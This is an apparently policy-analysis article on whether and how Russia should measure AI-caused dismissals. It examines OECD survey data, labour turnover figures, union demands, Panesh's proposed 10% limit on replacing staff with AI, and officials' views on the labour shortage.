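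In August 2026 SuperJob told Агентство «Москва» that it had recorded no dismissals in Russia for the unspoken reason "because of AI". It explained that employers still remember the labour shortage, which peaked in 2024, and are reluctant to let people go. When somebody leaves, it said, employers automate part of the job and divide the rest among colleagues. SuperJob added that AI has made it harder for juniors to find work in some fields, particularly software development.

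SuperJob's statement is useful for its description of how employers adjust, but it is weak evidence that no dismissals have happened. A job site has vacancies, CVs and survey answers but no access to dismissal orders, and it would not record reasons that employers do not state. Vostretsov could accept all of the statement and still say that cuts are being disguised.

Competition for office jobs is strong. Российская газета counted 27.2 CVs for each vacancy in marketing, advertising and public relations, and 20.7 in IT. AI might explain some of that, but so might weak demand in the wider economy, and these ratios don't separate the two.

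Russia's general shortage of workers makes AI's effect on jobs harder to see. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Labor in Russia* (2025), a set of slides by Russian researchers published by the Network of BRICS Scientific Research Institutes of Labor, describes a severe shortage that has grown since 2023, especially in manufacturing. With unemployment at about 2.2%, a dismissed support agent may find another job within weeks and never appear in the unemployment figures. The low rate therefore shows that most people who lose a job can find another, possibly on worse pay, but not how many lost a job because of AI.

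### The OECD survey does not cover Russia

On 1 December 2026, Коммерсантъ reported that 39% of employers using AI had increased their staff over the past year and 11% had reduced it. The figures come from a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The survey did not cover Russia, though a Russian reader could easily take the figures to describe Russian companies.

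The OECD's 2026 survey covered more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Luxembourg, Poland, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. In Belgium and Poland it surveyed only workers, so the findings about employers come from the other 11 countries.

The comparison between employers also doesn't establish whether AI reduces staff numbers. Among firms with AI, 11% had reduced their staff, compared with 12% of firms without it. This could mean that AI has little effect on staff numbers. It could also mean that growing companies are more likely to buy AI, and that some of them would have grown faster without it.

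The OECD also asked companies whose staff numbers had changed what part AI had played. Few named it as a major reason for cuts. Among those that linked cuts to AI, 38% had only frozen hiring, 28% had only dismissed people and 31% had done both. A count limited to dismissals would have missed the 38% that reduced their staff without dismissing anyone. That share could be higher in Russia if employers there behave as SuperJob describes.

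Nearly half of the companies that linked cuts to AI (47%) said beginners had suffered more than experienced staff, which fits SuperJob's account. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* adds that AI seems to pose a larger risk to low-skilled workers and to people who work for large employers. The finding on large employers fits Smirnykh's estimate. Agreement between different sources makes both findings somewhat more believable for Russia, though none of the sources provides a count of dismissals.

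Workers were more worried than their employers. About 8% of workers knew of AI-related cuts where they worked, and 16% seriously feared losing their own job to AI within a year. Among employers using AI, 71% expected it to have no effect on staff numbers over the same period. Many workers at a large company may know of the same dismissals, so the 8% doesn't measure the share of workers who lost a job.

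Rosstat could periodically survey employers using the OECD's questions, which separate hiring freezes from dismissals. Using the same wording would make Russia's results comparable with those of at least 11 other countries. It would still be difficult to tell whether AI was the cause, because the OECD also relies on employers' own explanations.

### From exposed jobs to dismissals

Even a perfect exposure estimate would barely narrow the possible number of dismissals, mainly because so many people leave their jobs anyway. About 5.9% of staff at the organisations that file Rosstat's turnover return left in the first quarter of 2026, equivalent to roughly 24% a year. If, over ten years, employers removed half of the 9.4 million jobs that Sberbank calls replaceable, they would cut an average of 470,000 a year. If turnover in those occupations were also 24%, more than a million people would leave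 them every year, even at the end of the decade, so employers could cut all 4.7 million jobs by not replacing some of the people who left.

They could also do it entirely through staff reductions, which would then run at about four times the present rate. The exposure estimate would be the same in both cases. Some dismissals seem likely, because the people who leave will not always hold the posts the employer wants to cut, but nobody can derive the number of dismissals from task scores.

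Smirnykh's estimates are closer to what the unions want to know, because they describe changes at actual firms. But the 21 people missing from a company of 1,000 might have been dismissed, resigned without being replaced, or never been hired. The estimates are also averages, so a few large layoffs could produce the same figure as many small reductions.

Scaling these estimates up to the whole country shows how uncertain the total is. If 29% of the roughly 35 million staff covered by the turnover return worked at firms with AI, and the average effect of 0.79 percentage points still held, AI would be removing a net total of about 80,000 posts a year. If the share were instead 5–6%, the Institute of Labour's figure for firms using AI, the net loss would be about 15,000. Both calculations apply an estimate from 2023 to the technology of 2026, and neither separates dismissals from unfilled posts.

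The available evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes Vostretsov's complaint. Russian employers are fairly likely to be reducing some office work by leaving posts empty and hiring fewer beginners. The researchers had no access to individual decisions inside companies, so they could not tell whether employers are also dismissing people because of AI and recording the dismissals as something else.

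## What the figures would be used for

Kuzmina wants figures on AI-caused dismissals so that the government can plan retraining. The cause of dismissals matters when deciding what to teach. Customer support jobs lost to weak demand may come back when the economy recovers, but those lost to AI probably won't, and colleges should train fewer people for them. The cause hardly matters for helping an individual worker. An employment centre can help a support agent find work without a national statistic, whether the agent lost the job to a chatbot or to weak demand.

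That decision requires figures by occupation and region, many of which would be very small. If employers reported 10,000 AI-caused dismissals in a year, a table covering more than 80 regions and ten occupational groups would have an average of about 12 people in each cell, or three a quarter. Rosstat would have to leave many of those cells blank. Two annual tables, one by occupation for the whole country and one by region for all occupations, would be more useful than a detailed quarterly table with many blank cells.

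The figures would also arrive too late to help the people they count. Someone dismissed at the start of a quarter could have used up even the longest ordinary severance almost two months before Rosstat published the figures for that quarter. So the count could help a region decide how many course places to fund the following year, but not whom to help now. The notices that employers send to the employment service before a staff reduction are better for that.

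A count of dismissals would miss much of the group Kuzmina worries about most. At the round table, she listed office clerks, beginners, women in office and administrative roles, and communications workers as at risk, Lenta.ru reported. She also said that entry-level vacancies had fallen by 29% worldwide, but the count would leave out graduates who are never hired. Figures on vacancies by required experience, which job sites already have, would measure that problem better.

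The count would also leave out people who need training to keep their current jobs. More than half of all employees will need such training by 2030, according to the headline of Российская газета's interview with FNPR head Sergei Chernogaev, *К 2030 году более 50 процентов сотрудников потребуется повышение квалификации* (2026). If that is roughly right, dismissed workers will be a small minority of the people who need courses.

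### What SOTSPROF wants before a cut

Vostretsov's demands of early December depend even less on a count of past dismissals. They include job guarantees, retraining, advance notice of AI and a union role in assessing its effect on particular jobs. He also wants companies to spend what they save through automation on training and on new, decently paid jobs, Псковская Лента Новостей reported. He said SOTSPROF will seek to have such measures written into law.

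Advance notice would tell unions about job cuts that companies don't currently have to report to them. The invented company that removed 60 support posts had to notify the union only about its 15 staff reductions. By then it could already have left 15 vacancies empty and lost 30 people through agreements and resignations, so the union might first hear of the plan when three-quarters of the posts had gone. If the company had to give notice when it ordered the AI system or started testing it, the union could argue about all 60.

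To assess the affected posts, the union would need to know which tasks the system will take over, when, and who will do the rest of the work. National exposure estimates could help the union decide where to look, but only the employer could provide these details, and it may not know them until it has tried the system.

To spend the savings on training, the company would need to calculate them in roubles. If its support agents earn 70,000 roubles a month, which is within the range Sberbank's analysts gave for the jobs easiest to automate, the 45 people who left had cost it 37.8 million roubles a year in wages. The 15 vacant posts had cost nothing. The company would subtract the price of the AI system from the 37.8 million and, in the first year, also subtract the 6.3 to 8.4 million roubles that the departures cost. A union could reasonably dispute several of these figures, but it would need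 access to the company's accounts to do so.

A count could still help later by showing whether such measures had reduced dismissals. But a company that had guaranteed its workers' jobs would have a reason to attribute any job cuts to something other than AI.

### A 10% limit on replacement

Kaplan Panesh, an LDPR deputy who was then deputy chair of the Duma's budget and tax committee, made a much stricter proposal at the St Petersburg economic forum in June 2026. He wants the law to bar companies from replacing more than 10% of their staff with AI in a year. He cited an American IT company that, he said, had dismissed 30,000 people in a month after they trained the AI that replaced them. He told Life.ru, which published the proposal in *Чтобы прогресс не шёл по головам* (2026), that Russian law would allow this as a staff reduction.

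The rest of the plan, as described in Regions.ru's *ИИ заменяет людей на работе* (2026), is as follows:

- Firms with up to 15 staff could replace a larger share, but would have to give extra guarantees of retraining.
- An employer could dismiss someone because of AI only after retraining them and offering them every alternative vacancy. The rule would be looser for fully automated posts, but those workers would still have a right to training and a new job at the old employer's expense.
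- A public register would list companies that adopt AI and shed more than 5% of their staff in a year. They would have to report how many people they had retrained and placed in work.
- Companies that use AI but keep or retrain their staff would pay less profit tax, for example 1–2% less if they retrained at least 70% of the people they had planned to replace.

Whether a company broke the limit would depend on what counts as replacement. The table shows the results for the invented company under three possible definitions, first if the 200 support posts were its only posts and then if it had 1,000 posts in total.

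| What counts as replacement | Number | Share of 200 posts | Share of 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reductions | 15 | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| All AI-caused dismissals | 41 | 20.5% | 4.1% |
| All posts removed | 60 | 30% | 6% |

The smaller company is within the 10% limit under the first definition and well over it under the other two. The larger one is below the limit under all three. It could remove 100 posts a year, half of its support department, without breaking the rule. A company that used its full allowance every year would lose 41% of its staff in five years. The limit would slow the fastest cuts and give people more time to find other work, but it would not protect a particular occupation.

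Enforcing the limit would require a verified figure for every firm, which Rosstat's confidentiality rule would prevent it from providing. Another body, perhaps the labour inspectorate, would have to collect separate reports and check them against staffing tables and dismissal orders. In every disputed case, it would also have to decide whether AI caused the dismissal, and a penalty would depend on that decision.

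Employers would have good reasons to under-report dismissals caused by AI. A Russian company now faces few consequences for naming AI as the cause of a cut. Under Panesh's plan, a company that did so could be listed on a public register, required to retrain people before dismissing them, and banned from making further cuts that year. An ordinary staff reduction would be cheaper and faster, so employers would presumably attribute the cuts to a reorganisation or falling sales.

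The tax relief, by contrast, would give companies a reason to overstate how many people they had planned to replace. A company could announce that it had planned to replace ten people, send seven of them on a short course, and keep everyone. It would then meet the 70% condition, since the plan as reported sets no minimum number. If its annual profit were a billion roubles, it would pay 250 million in profit tax. A 1% cut in that bill would be worth 2.5 million, probably far more than seven short courses cost.

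These incentives could also distort Rosstat's count. A company that had told the register that AI played no part in its job cuts would be unlikely to tell Rosstat otherwise, even in confidence. Deputies who want both a limit and accurate statistics could base the limit on something easier to check, such as the total fall in staff at companies that use AI. That limit would also apply to companies that cut staff because their sales had collapsed, so it would need exceptions, which employers would argue over.

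### Kavshar and the Labour Ministry

Kavshar, who belongs to the same party as Panesh, sees much less need for restrictions. She does not expect mass job cuts, and describes predictions of vanishing occupations and millions of unemployed people as hypotheses. In November she pointed to low unemployment and an acute shortage of staff, according to Коммерсантъ. She gave the example of call-centre operators, whom AI will replace according to some forecasts. She argued that it is hard to say yet whether this will happen, because customers still try to reach a person and bots can be especially awkward for older people.

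This is a sensible reason not to base laws on exposure estimates, which don't account for whether customers accept the result. But customers' preferences may not prevent most of the dismissals, because a bank can keep a few operators for people who insist on a human and cut most of the rest.

Her main proposal, which she described to RIA Novosti on the day of the round table, is for officials to teach companies how to raise productivity with AI without cutting staff. She thinks small and medium-sized firms hoping to shed workers have misunderstood other companies' successes. She attributes the lack of mass AI cuts at large companies to good strategic planning. Агентство «Москва» mentioned media reports of foreign employers cutting their AI spending and bringing staff back, which gives some support to the idea that employers misjudge AI.

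Smirnykh's results fit the rest of the argument less well because the effect was larger at large firms than at small ones. A fall of about 2% is hardly a mass cut, so the results do not refute Kavshar, but they give no reason to think large companies need less attention. If small firms are the problem, a new line on the turnover return would miss them. To find out whether employers were making mistakes, Rosstat would also have to ask whether they later refilled the posts.

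Kavshar also wants regulation, but wants deputies to base it on the effects of AI they observe. This approach depends on good data even more than Panesh's plan does, because someone has to notice when the effects become serious. If deputies relied on a count that missed most AI-caused dismissals, they could wait a long time before acting. They would do better to choose in advance a trigger for action that does not depend on employers naming the cause, such as a sustained fall in the number of support agents at companies that use AI.

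Deputy labour minister Dmitry Platygin told the round table that AI would bring new occupations instead of mass job losses. As Life.ru reported in *Не увольнения, а новые профессии* (2026), he recalled that people had similar fears when factories introduced machine tools, and said technological change had always increased employment in every sphere. He expects jobs that depend on empathy and personal care to be especially hard to automate.

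A good deal of history supports this as a claim about total employment over several decades. But "in every sphere" goes too far, since tractors and combine harvesters greatly reduced the number of people working in farming. The total also does not show what happens to particular people. If AI created 50,000 jobs for specialists in the same year that 50,000 support agents lost theirs to it, Platygin would be right about the total, but Kuzmina would still have 50,000 people to retrain. A count of dismissals could not show that Platygin was wrong, because it leaves out the new jobs.

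### The labour shortage

Many Russian politicians treat AI mainly as a way to cope with too few workers. President Vladimir Putin said in November that it would help with demographic pressures and the labour shortage, according to Lenta.ru. Svetlana Bessarab, a member of the Duma's labour committee, made the same case in September, as Парламентская газета reported. Chernogaev told Российская газета that Rosstat expects the population to shrink by almost 7.7 million by 2046 and the Labour Ministry expects the economy to need another 3.1 million workers by 2030.

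If employers cannot fill their vacancies, software that does some of the work harms nobody directly, and dismissed workers should find other jobs fairly easily. Recording dismissals caused by AI could then seem like a lot of paperwork for a minor problem.

But the government's own estimates suggest that the shortage might not last. In June, deputy prime minister Tatyana Golikova said that realising 30% of the potential of AI and other new technologies could cut the economy's need for workers by 10%. Ferra.ru's *В России оценили влияние новых технологий на потребность в кадрах* (2026) attributes this preliminary calculation to the Labour Ministry and Sberbank, which used foreign research and data on 900 occupational groups. Ten per cent of the roughly 75 million people in work is 7.5 million, more than twice the 3.1 million extra workers that the ministry expects to need. The two figures may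 not cover the same period, and companies could use the freed labour to produce more. Still, if both figures are right, the shortage may not absorb everyone whom AI displaces.

The labour market is already cooling in some places. Российская газета reported in October that the number of unemployed people had risen in a year by 70% in Moscow and 84% in the Urals, and that companies were hiring less and dismissing more. The experts it cited called this a return to normal after unemployment of 2.1%. That is plausible, because unemployment can rise by a large percentage from such a low level and still be low.

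To help displaced workers, a shortage also has to be in jobs they can do. A factory that needs welders gains little from a bank dismissing support agents unless some of them are willing to retrain, and perhaps to move. The Social Fund's employment records could show how often people make such a switch. Chernogaev adds that a shortage does not guarantee good work, since an employer can respond by modernising or by loading more work onto the existing staff. Dismissal figures would not measure the extra workload.

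### The cost to employers

No Russian employers' association is known to have taken a position on extra reporting about AI. Companies would probably object to the paperwork, and perhaps to the question itself. SuperJob told Агентство «Москва» that companies and workers are fairly sceptical about how much of their work AI can automate, and that workers expect less of AI than they did a year ago.

The paperwork would be modest for the economy as a whole. If personnel staff at large and medium-sized organisations spent five minutes recording the cause of each of about 2 million departures a quarter, they would spend roughly 670,000 hours a year on it, the work of about 340 full-time employees. A sample survey would take far less work. Panesh's register and SOTSPROF's workplace assessments would be a much greater burden on the affected companies, because they involve negotiation, training and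 outside checks.

### What the law provides for now

The framework AI law of summer 2026 would not help any of these plans much, because it has no provisions on the labour market, as Коммерсантъ noted.

SOTSPROF's proposed advance notice and Panesh's proposed limit would need changes to the Labour Code, and Panesh's proposed tax relief would need changes to the Tax Code. The statistics FNPR wants are the easiest to introduce, because the government and Rosstat could add them without a new law.

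Псковская Лента Новостей reported that in November Putin proposed updating the national AI strategy to run until 2036, with attention to how people and autonomous systems work together. Such a strategy sets goals for the government and does not itself require employers to report anything, but it could include an instruction to Rosstat and the Labour Ministry to measure AI's effect on jobs.
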